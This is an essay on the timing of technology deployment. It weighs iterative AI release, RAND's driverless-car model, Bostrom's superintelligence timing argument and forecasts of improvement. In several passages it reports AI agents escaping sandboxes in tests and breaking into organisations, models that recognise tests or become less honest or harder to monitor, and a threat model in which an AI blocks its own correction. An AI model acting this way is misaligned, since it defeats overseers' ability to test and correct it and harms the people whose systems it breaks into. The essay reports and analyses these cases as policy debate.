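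A pause also doesn't have to end in a jump. A regulator could let training runs grow by a fixed amount each year and check the results before allowing the next increase. Altman suggested something close to this in the same essay, writing that the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also supports an organisation that would help the world slow frontier development when needed. The overhang is a more serious problem if a pause collapses suddenly, for instance because one country breaks the agreement and everyone else rushes to catch up.

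The argument is harder to accept from OpenAI because of the company's own growth. Axios reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a single site in Texas. If scarce computing power is what keeps progress gradual, building sites like this makes progress less gradual even if nobody pauses. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Altman's essay made a related objection that the release of ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between developers. Society may therefore learn about today's models from early release but have less time to prepare for the next ones, and the calculation with the $1 million flaw omits this possible loss of time.

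A little evidence suggests that pausing training is useful. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause was far too short to test the overhang argument. It also shows how the two sides can fail to address each other's arguments, because OpenAI needed time to make the repairs but learned that its defences were inadequate only through an incident with a working model.

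### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that iterative deployment fails once an AI becomes powerful enough to escape human correction. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can find and repair faults before that point, but that afterwards an AI with the wrong goals could prevent the repair, and they expect that it would kill everyone. Because all the testing takes place before that point, the results have to hold the first time an AI passes it.

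They have two main reasons for doubting that the results will hold. One is that a weak system has little to gain from resisting its developers, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do once resistance could succeed. The other is that training may produce goals that only happen to match the intended ones during training. They compare this with the human taste for sweet food, which evolved because it led people to energy-rich food. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Nobody could have seen this gap between sweetness and energy by watching what early humans ate, because the sweeteners did not exist yet.

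Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that researchers learn a great deal from weak systems, but they object that one step will always remain untested and that a mistake at that step would be fatal. They want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

People who expect gradual change agree that the last step is dangerous but think earlier steps can prepare developers for it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, made this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to an essay by Yudkowsky. He accepted that developers have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but argued that earlier experiments and failures can teach them how. If progress is gradual, the first system able to escape correction will be only slightly stronger than one researchers have already studied. Weaker systems may try to deceive people and get caught, which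 would give researchers real cases to work on. Weaker systems can also help supervise their successors, and OpenAI says that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training.

This is a good answer to the claim that nothing carries over. But small steps help only if people have time to learn from each one, and Altman himself expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly. If finding and fixing a fault takes three months and a stronger model arrives every month, the developer falls further behind with each release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, and TheZvi complained that the release cycle had become too fast.

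A long run of safe releases can't decide the matter, since both sides expect developers to be able to correct weak systems. Testing whether safeguards still work as models become stronger is more informative. The gradual view would gain support if researchers repeatedly chose a safeguard in advance, applied it unchanged to a much stronger model and found that it worked as well as they had predicted. It would also gain support if the failures of strong models were larger versions of failures already seen in weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if safeguards kept breaking in new ways with each generation, or if models behaved well only when they could tell they were being tested. OpenAI takes the last possibility seriously and, according to The Indian Express, asks developers in its training guidelines to track whether models recognise tests.

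The evidence so far is mixed. Astra's perfect record with the decoys supports the gradual view, unless the model recognised them as decoys. GPT-6.1 Astra was then less honest than its predecessor, so good behaviour did not carry over even to the next version, although OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. Perhaps most worrying for the gradual view, OpenAI itself says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Christiano's reply depends on people noticing small failures before large ones, and they will notice fewer small failures if that trend continues.

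## The case that delay costs more than early mistakes

Early release can make sense even if nobody learns anything from it. While a useful technology stays off the market, people keep suffering from the problems it would have solved. If those problems do more harm than an imperfect system would, waiting is more dangerous than releasing it.

The clearest calculation of this kind comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, compared two policies for driverless cars. The permissive policy allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the strict one delays sales until they are 75% or 90% safer. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so the choice could affect many lives.

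### How the calculation works

The underlying model estimates how many people would die on the roads each year with automated cars and without them. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user has to supply. The inputs include how much people will drive, how fast ordinary cars become safer, how quickly automated cars spread, how safe these are at first and later, and how far owners can upgrade the ones they already have. Kalra and Groves didn't try to predict these figures. They ran 500 scenarios instead, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail:

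| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | By 2060 | By 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saves about 520,000 more lives in this scenario. It also does better in the short term in most of the other scenarios, and in the long term in all of them.

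Waiting for safer automated cars saves fewer lives because people replace their cars slowly, so a late start delays the spread of the technology. A rough version of the calculation uses three assumptions: 37,000 people would die every year without automated cars, the cars spread at a steady rate until the dates in the table, and the early ones improve steadily until 2035. Early introduction then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070, and late introduction about 400,000. Only about 50,000 of the lives saved by early introduction are saved before 2035, while the cars are still imperfect. Most of the advantage comes later, because by 2040 automated cars drive 40% of all miles with early introduction and none with late introduction.

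The result therefore depends mainly on how long the cars would take to become nearly perfect if regulators kept them off the market. In the late scenario, this takes until 2040. If it took only until 2026, the two policies would save about the same number of lives in the rough calculation, because people adopt safer cars faster. Kalra and Groves also found that waiting could save about as many lives if cars improved rapidly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible because the software learns largely from experience on the road.

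By comparison, safety at launch hardly matters. If the first cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers but still became 90% safer by 2035, early introduction would save only about 6,000 fewer lives in the rough calculation. But if the cars stayed 10% more dangerous and nobody withdrew them, they would cause about 90,000 extra deaths by 2070. The benefit of early introduction therefore depends almost entirely on the forecast that the cars will improve.

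Kalra and Groves did not argue for selling cars of unknown safety, however. Their permissive policy requires a car that really is 10% safer, and RAND admitted that there was no accepted way to measure this. Earlier research had found that proving a car's safety on public roads before its release would take decades or longer, according to RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). A regulator who wanted to apply the 10% rule in 2020 would have had to guess. (RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a company that develops automated vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.)

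### What happened on the roads

Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and many other forecasts about driverless cars were also wrong. Companies instead introduced small fleets of robotaxis, which made it possible to test another of RAND's worries. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* had reported Groves's warning that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years" if early deaths caught the public unprepared. Kalra thought that a backlash could lead to more deaths than anything else, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect.

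Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off a backlash of this kind. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

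But the backlash ended only one company's service. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept expanding. California's complaint was partly about the company's lack of candour, so a more open company might have survived the same crash.

Waymo has the best safety evidence. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, though the paper went through peer review. The 85% figure is rough because serious crashes are rare. The study also covers too few miles to show how many deaths the cars prevent, since the United States has just over one road death per 100 million miles and human drivers would probably have caused no more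 than one over the same distance.

If these figures are even roughly right, they strengthen the case for expanding Waymo's service now. Cars this safe could save thousands of lives a year if enough people used them. But the figures weaken RAND's case for having sold much worse cars earlier, because Waymo's cars became this safe with very little use. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, more than 50,000 times the distance in the study. Waymo began with trained safety drivers, then ran its own small fleets on streets it had mapped, and did much of its testing in simulation. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible, but something fairly close to it may have happened. The main reservation is that a car for sale to the public would have to cope with many more kinds of road and weather.

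### Why cars are a favourable case

Few technologies suit early action as well as automated cars. Governments already count road deaths, so a regulator can compare the harm from automated cars with harm of the same kind. If the regulator guesses wrong about safety, the harm is limited, because a crash can kill several people but not a whole city, and a company can take its whole robotaxi fleet off the road within days, as Cruise did.

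Recalling a self-driving car's software doesn't guarantee a repair, and a fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, said the violations had continued after an earlier update. Still, the district could count the violations, because its buses carry cameras. Most hospitals could not do the same with an AI scribe's errors, since they have probably never counted the errors in notes doctors write themselves.

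### Bostrom's argument about superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to everyone alive. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the danger from advanced AI a serious subject, so his new argument surprised many readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure most of what kills them.

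He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

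(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare an immediate launch with no launch at all. Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's model roughly 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. Suppose the risk is 20%, and a year of safety work would reduce it by a tenth, to 18%. The chance that the launch goes well rises from 80% to 82%, which is also a gain of 2.5%. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and the best delay is about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many such combinations, including these:

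| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress in reducing risk favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because a short wait is enough. If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it would still be about 19% after the recommended wait of 9.4 years.

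Some of these results change completely under other reasonable assumptions. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching now is best again. The results vary less if safety work halves the risk every year. Starting from a 50% risk, the best delay is then between three and four years under all of these assumptions.

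Bostrom also recommends less haste than readers might infer from the 97% figure. His argument supports early development more than early release. He separates the time it takes to build the system from a deliberate pause before its wide release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it and get its help. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

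During the pause, developers would keep testing the system and launch it only once the results were good enough. The tests in Bostrom's model usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and he stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. That condition may be the weakest part of the plan, since a company would have to hold back its most valuable product while rivals caught up. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, push the work into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He says the analysis doesn't imply particular policies on its own.

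### The objections to Bostrom

Most critics reject the premises, not the arithmetic. In the comments on the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* post at LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader complained that the answer is built into the moral premise. If only people alive today matter, and only AI can give them immensely long lives, the reader argued, then of course they should gamble almost everything on it. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this person-affecting view overall but thinks it worth working out. He added that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on future generations. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, and many people alive today want humanity to continue after them.

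When future generations count, the acceptable risk is much lower. An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, suggests that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors would accept more. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares the danger from AI with other threats that could destroy humanity's future, such as engineered diseases. Delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is the larger danger, but to raise it if the other threats are larger, because superintelligence could have protected people from them.

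Other LessWrong readers thought Bostrom had left out important outcomes. A few powerful people might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else for ever, in which case 1,400 years of life might be worse than death. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress would justify a longer wait. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. But he treats this as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate its likelihood, so his main results leave out the possibility that medicine extends lives without superintelligence.

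In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he is one of the existing people whose interests the calculation is meant to serve.

### Altman's "some bad things"

Sam Altman made a more modest argument in an interview with Politico on 4 October. He said that society should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for people's agency, according to The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*. While explaining how OpenAI differs from Anthropic, he described the view that AI is so dangerous that a single laboratory should keep it and decide how to share the benefits. He called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off" and would reject it even if it ended major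 hacks and scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than harm.

*Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Altman excluded "really catastrophic risks" from what people should accept, and that he still supported slowing the development of the most advanced models. These risks include a serious loss of control over AI, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI*. Altman bases his case on the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He does not promise that better models will remove the harms, although some critics thought he did.

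Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) collected several of the angry replies. Adam Carlson, who runs a polling company, objected that Altman hadn't specified which bad things he meant. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, said that AI companies were asking the public to accept harm for the sake of "their massive profits". Carlson's objection is more useful, because nobody can check whether the benefits are larger than the harms without knowing what the harms are. RAND could compare deaths with deaths, but Altman specified neither the harms nor the benefits he was comparing.

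Excluding catastrophes is sensible, but it works only if people can tell in advance which failures will be catastrophic. According to The Decoder, Altman earlier told developers that failures of AI agents are "maybe catastrophic" but so rare that people will gradually stop being careful and trust them. He had resolved not to give OpenAI's coding agent full access to his computer, but gave in after two hours.

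### Who agreed, and who pays

Someone who lets an agent into their own computer has at least chosen the risk, but Altman's appeal to agency does little to justify harm to people who never chose to use the technology, such as those at a company the agent then breaks into. In the week before the interview, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its platform had broken into or damaged more than 100 organisations, according to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

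RAND's calculation has a similar problem. Introducing the cars early may save more people in total but kill some who would otherwise have lived. The risk also falls on people who didn't choose it, like the woman in San Francisco, who hadn't ordered a robotaxi. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver could also be more dangerous than a sober and attentive one, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Careful drivers might therefore be less safe if they switched, even though most people would be safer.

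Supporters of early action can fairly reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Nobody consents to being hit by a drunk driver, and a regulator who keeps safer cars off the road leaves everyone exposed to that risk. If consent were always necessary, nobody could drive. The objection that early action puts people at risk without their consent is stronger when the benefits go to others, or when victims can't get compensation. A car company can pay an injured pedestrian, and knowing it may have to pay gives it a reason to be careful.

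No one can be compensated if superintelligence kills everyone. Consent is also harder to obtain. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the patient's preferences play no part in Bostrom's surgery analogy, because a social planner decides when to operate. A real patient can refuse surgery, and the operation risks only that patient's life.

Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while young people with comfortable lives should prefer a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many policymakers think right, would therefore usually shorten the best delay. It would lengthen the delay if about 70 years were already a full life, because the young would then be risking the years that matter most, but Bostrom rejects that view. He works out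 these preferences from how long and how well people can expect to live, and grants that what they actually want may differ, since an old person might prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild.

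## The objection that forecasts excuse present risks

Most arguments for early action depend on AI systems improving. Critics object that people who reason this way can excuse almost any present failure by saying it will be fixed later. Several arguments support this objection, and some are much better than others.

### Failures that never count

Suppose a hospital finds that its AI scribe has written down the wrong drug, and the vendor answers that a later version will be better. The vendor may well be right, but it hasn't given a date, so no observation could prove it wrong. If the next version makes the same mistake, the one after it might not. Philosophers of science call such a claim unfalsifiable.

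More testing doesn't fully solve this. If the vendor releases a new version every three months and a careful outside test takes six, every published result describes a version that the vendor has already replaced twice. Will Falk complained that better generations of scribes had appeared since the Ontario audit's tests, and the same complaint would then be true of every test. Yet an old result can still be informative. For example, most of the alarms from Epic's sepsis model were still false after its upgrade.

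The objection succeeds only against forecasts that lack a date or a measure. "Errors will halve within a year" has both and is easy to check. An undated forecast is no reason to accept a product's present risks, even if it turns out to be true, because a vendor could make the same forecast about a product that never improves.

Critics sometimes attribute a promise of improvement to people who did not make one. Cybernews' editorial *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* quotes Sam Altman's remark about accepting "some bad things", then explains that we should tolerate rogue AI agents "because they're going to get better in the future". Altman had made no such promise. The mistake is understandable, since AI companies promise improvement so often that readers expect to hear it. The editorial also asks how many patients would die or fall ill while medical AI improved, which is a good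 question but better put to Falk than to Altman.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, found a related fault in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Some ethicists were already asking whether everyone would have a right to technologies that made people immortal, though nobody knew how to build them. Nordmann noticed that such discussions begin with something that might happen and end with a consequence that demands attention now. Somewhere in between, the "might" disappears. His clearest example runs roughly like this:

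1. If medicine could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder.
2. Nobody can prove that research will fail to abolish ageing.
3. So anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts the first step. The fault lies in moving from the second to the third, because the conclusion requires success to be likely within a relevant time, and the second step establishes only that nobody has ruled it out. The argument also reverses the burden of proof by making doubters show that a project is unlikely to work, when the people who want money and attention for it should have to show that it is likely to.

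Extrapolation can hide the same fault. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, roughly four years later. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020. But two measurements are compatible with almost any forecast. By 2020 the speed would have reached about four words a minute if it had kept rising by the same amount each year, and tens of thousands if it had kept multiplying by the same factor. Nordmann's deeper objection was that spelling by concentration isn't an early form of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend.

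In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI systems, said that "People should stop training radiologists now" because AI would obviously outpace them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but it also employs 55% more radiologists than it did then, according to Prospect. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. He was right that hospitals would find uses for AI in radiology, but that didn't mean they would need fewer radiologists. If medical schools had taken his advice, they would have created a shortage that took years to repair.

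Nordmann accepts some extrapolation. He contrasts these debates with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. AI meets this standard better than nanotechnology did in 2007, because working AI systems exist and researchers can measure them repeatedly. But Nordmann seems too strict about unlikely outcomes. A one in five chance of a large benefit can justify modest preparation, such as putting a hospital's records in order. Armin Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, accepts speculation as long as people first clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on.

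### How promises become requirements

Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises supply much of the momentum behind new technologies, especially when a product has not yet been shown to be useful and still needs investors' money. Harro van Lente, a co-author of Borup, Brown and colleagues' *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), described how a promise can become an obligation. Researchers promise a capability to win money and allies, funders write it into their plans, and rivals feel they have to keep up. The researchers must then deliver what they promised, and few people still ask whether it was worth having.

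Pete Hegseth's memorandum on military AI similarly based a 30-day deadline for deploying models on the expectation that they would keep improving. The deadline gives a vendor that wants more time for testing a commercial reason not to take it. On a smaller scale, Ontario gave its scribe vendors credit for promising to keep improving their accuracy.

*Shifting tenses* (Brown, 2006) discusses a shift from "regimes of truth" to "regimes of hope", in which people judge a technology less by what researchers have established than by what it may become. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly argues that the belief that artificial general intelligence is imminent has shaped investment, government policy and economic expectations, and raises the question of what happens if the belief is wrong.

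This research explains why people believe promises, but it can't show which promises are true. Successful technologies also needed early believers, and some expectations help to fulfil themselves. Nordmann's example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every couple of years. The industry used the forecast as a plan, and it stayed roughly true for decades. Still, spending on AI is weak evidence that AI will improve as promised, because investors would have spent just as much on a promise that later failed.

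### Dependence

Adoption also makes it harder to act on a risk discovered later, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose removing a new AI scribe costs a hospital $10,000 in the first month. Two years later the hospital has let its typists go and rebuilt its records around the tool, so removal costs $1 million. If someone then discovers a fault that does $500,000 of damage, the hospital will rationally keep a tool it would have removed in the first month.

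Dependence on AI can be social as well as technical. In IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology*, Ramy Rahman, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, said that a firm can stop some uses of AI but will meet much more resistance from staff if it tries to go further. He recommends tighter restrictions rather than a shutdown.

This resistance may mean that people find the tools useful, so dependence alone doesn't prove that adoption was a mistake. Buyers can also limit their dependence by maintaining the old procedure and choosing software that another firm can replace. But they have less reason to do either if they expect the tools to improve. A hospital that expects a perfect scribe next year is unlikely to pay typists to stay in practice. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would also have left fewer people to fall back on.

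### Forecasters who sell the product

Many of the people who forecast AI progress profit if others believe them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AI to enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year. In January the Centre's author judged that none of this had happened. Three misses don't prove much, since a forecast that misses its date may come true soon afterwards, but all three erred in the direction that would attract investors.

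Warnings can serve a company's interests too. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry's power, sees companies' recent calls for slower development and outside checks mainly as a way to shed responsibility. She told IT Brew that basic protections such as access control and sound data handling are "apparently an afterthought" to many developers. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) also suspect the industry's motives but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

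A conflict of interest is a reason to give a forecaster's word less weight, but it is no reason to doubt a measurement that outsiders can repeat. Developers also see unreleased models, so they may know things that their critics don't. Critics have financial interests too, such as book sales, though these are usually smaller.

A buyer can test whether a vendor believes its forecast by asking it to share the risk. A company that expects its AI scribe's errors to halve within a year should be willing to offer the hospital a refund if they don't. A refusal would suggest that the company is less confident than its forecast implies.

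### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest alternative to planning around forecasts of capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and predict that it will transform the economy over decades. They expect better methods to come first, then useful products, and then a slow period in which people and institutions learn to use them well. They think rapid progress in methods doesn't remove the delays at the later stages. Driverless cars, for example, took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand road testing.

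*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, does not predict that AI will stop improving. It says that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to its view. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society should concentrate its efforts on deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone has a sound basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. They therefore advise governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. These "no regret" policies include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments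 to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, to reduce the uncertainty. They are more cautious about promoting open models, which anyone can download. Open models would prevent a few companies from controlling AI but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, so they want governments to be ready to change course.

They still support adoption. They criticise New York City for a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, apparently after inadequate testing, but they fear that if governments move too slowly, people will turn to private chatbots that are less accountable. They call the choice between regulation and adoption a false one, and point out that clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to much wider use. Narayanan, in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

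This advice is sensible, but two of the claims behind it look doubtful. One is that safety concerns already slow adoption sharply where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is Epic's first sepsis model, which used as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the company's tests, it therefore got credit for detecting cases that doctors had already caught. Yet hundreds of hospitals installed it, which suggests that buyers are less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

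The claim that risks arise at deployment is also doubtful, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A regulator who watched only released products would have missed the break-in, even if Narayanan and Kapoor called an evaluation with a route to the outside world a kind of deployment.

### Ignoring a trend is also a forecast

Defenders of early action reply that nobody can avoid forecasting. A hospital that signs a five-year contract with a typing service is betting that AI scribes won't be clearly better in that time. If it judges AI scribes only by today's error rate, it assumes that the rate will stay the same, which is probably the least likely outcome.

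Sceptics also make forecasts that are hard to refute. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise a 2024 essay on scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and computing power: "Scaling will run out. The question is when." An AI company could defend a faulty product with the same kind of undated forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor have also made more specific predictions, such as that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test these, although "meaningfully" leaves room for argument.

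Some sceptical judgements look weaker now than when they were made. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could well be false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating an uncertain outcome as if it were as likely as not. Twenty years later, Bostrom's request looks modest. Narayanan's position has shifted. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, and that researchers were nowhere close to this. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said people should take that possibility seriously. The newer version is a better claim because it is easier to prove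 wrong.

People can take a trend seriously without acting on it today. In *AI #154*, published in February, Zvi judged that fully autonomous AI agents weren't yet secure or reliable enough. He thought it would be wrong to dismiss them as hype, but because he expected them to improve, he favored waiting and returning to them in a few months.

### When an appeal to improvement is legitimate

A forecast can justify accepting a present risk if it comes with a date, a measure, a limit on the harm in the meantime and a consequence if the improvement doesn't happen. A hospital could write all four into its contract for an AI scribe. By next October, no more than one in a thousand of the scribe's notes may record the wrong drug, when tested on recordings that the hospital chooses and the vendor hasn't heard. Until then, only two clinics may use the scribe, and a doctor must sign every note. If the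 scribe fails the test, the vendor must refund the fee and pay for the return to the old system.

The limit has to cover total harm as well as the error rate, which is why the contract limits the number of clinics. If the scribe's error rate halves every year while the number of notes triples, the number of faulty notes rises by half each year, even though the vendor can truthfully report rapid improvement.

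A rule for withdrawing a technology matters most when the forecast of its improvement is wrong. In the rough version of RAND's calculation, a rule that took driverless cars off the road in 2030 if they were still 10% more dangerous than human drivers would have cut the extra deaths from about 90,000 to below 4,000. The rule works only if withdrawal is still practical by then, so a regulator would also have to keep people from becoming too dependent on the cars.

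Hegseth's memorandum does badly by this standard. It sets deadlines for deploying models but none for making them reliable, and it doesn't specify what happens if the models fail to improve. Matt Clifford's pilots for the British government come closer to meeting the standard, since each is expanded only if it succeeds.

If a patient dies because of a wrong note, a refund can't undo the harm. When harm is irreversible, the hospital has to rely mainly on limiting what the AI scribe can do, and the requirement that a doctor sign its notes must be in place before the scribe's first appointment.

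## The case for putting safeguards in place early

A safeguard that has to be ready on a system's first day takes time to prepare. A hospital can write a sign-off rule in a week, but a national law on dangerous AI models may take years, and so may the research needed to decide what it should require. People who expect AI to keep improving can therefore treat that as a reason to start on safeguards now.

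The arithmetic for preparing for a danger is the same as for the hospital preparing for a better model. Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away and a working law takes three years to put in place. If legislators start today, the public will be unprotected for one year, but if they wait until the capability appears, it will be unprotected for three. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI's encounter with politics to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse a sentient tree that needs a full day to say hello.

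### The evidence dilemma

Legislators who act early have to write the law before anyone has seen the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) aims to help them with this "evidence dilemma". Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which is part of a series that governments commissioned at a summit in Bletchley, England. As the law firm Wiggin summarises the dilemma, AI advances rapidly, while evidence about new risks and ways to reduce them emerges slowly. Acting too early can also entrench a measure that doesn't work.

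Collingridge described something similar in 1980, but in his version the knowledge eventually arrives. Knowledge about AI may keep going out of date, which was Falk's complaint about the scribe tests. Some models can also recognise the setting they are running in and adjust their behaviour, which makes safety tests less reliable, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Evidence may therefore become harder to gather as it becomes more important.

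In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of evidence can delay regulation indefinitely. They say the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to measure familiar harms than new or diffuse ones. Regulators may never act if they must first prove harm and only regulation would make companies hand over the proof. They also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

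The tobacco comparison is the weaker argument. Scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer by the mid-1960s, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophes doesn't exist yet, and someone who asks for it may be sincere. The point about who holds the evidence is stronger because it applies whether or not anyone is stalling.

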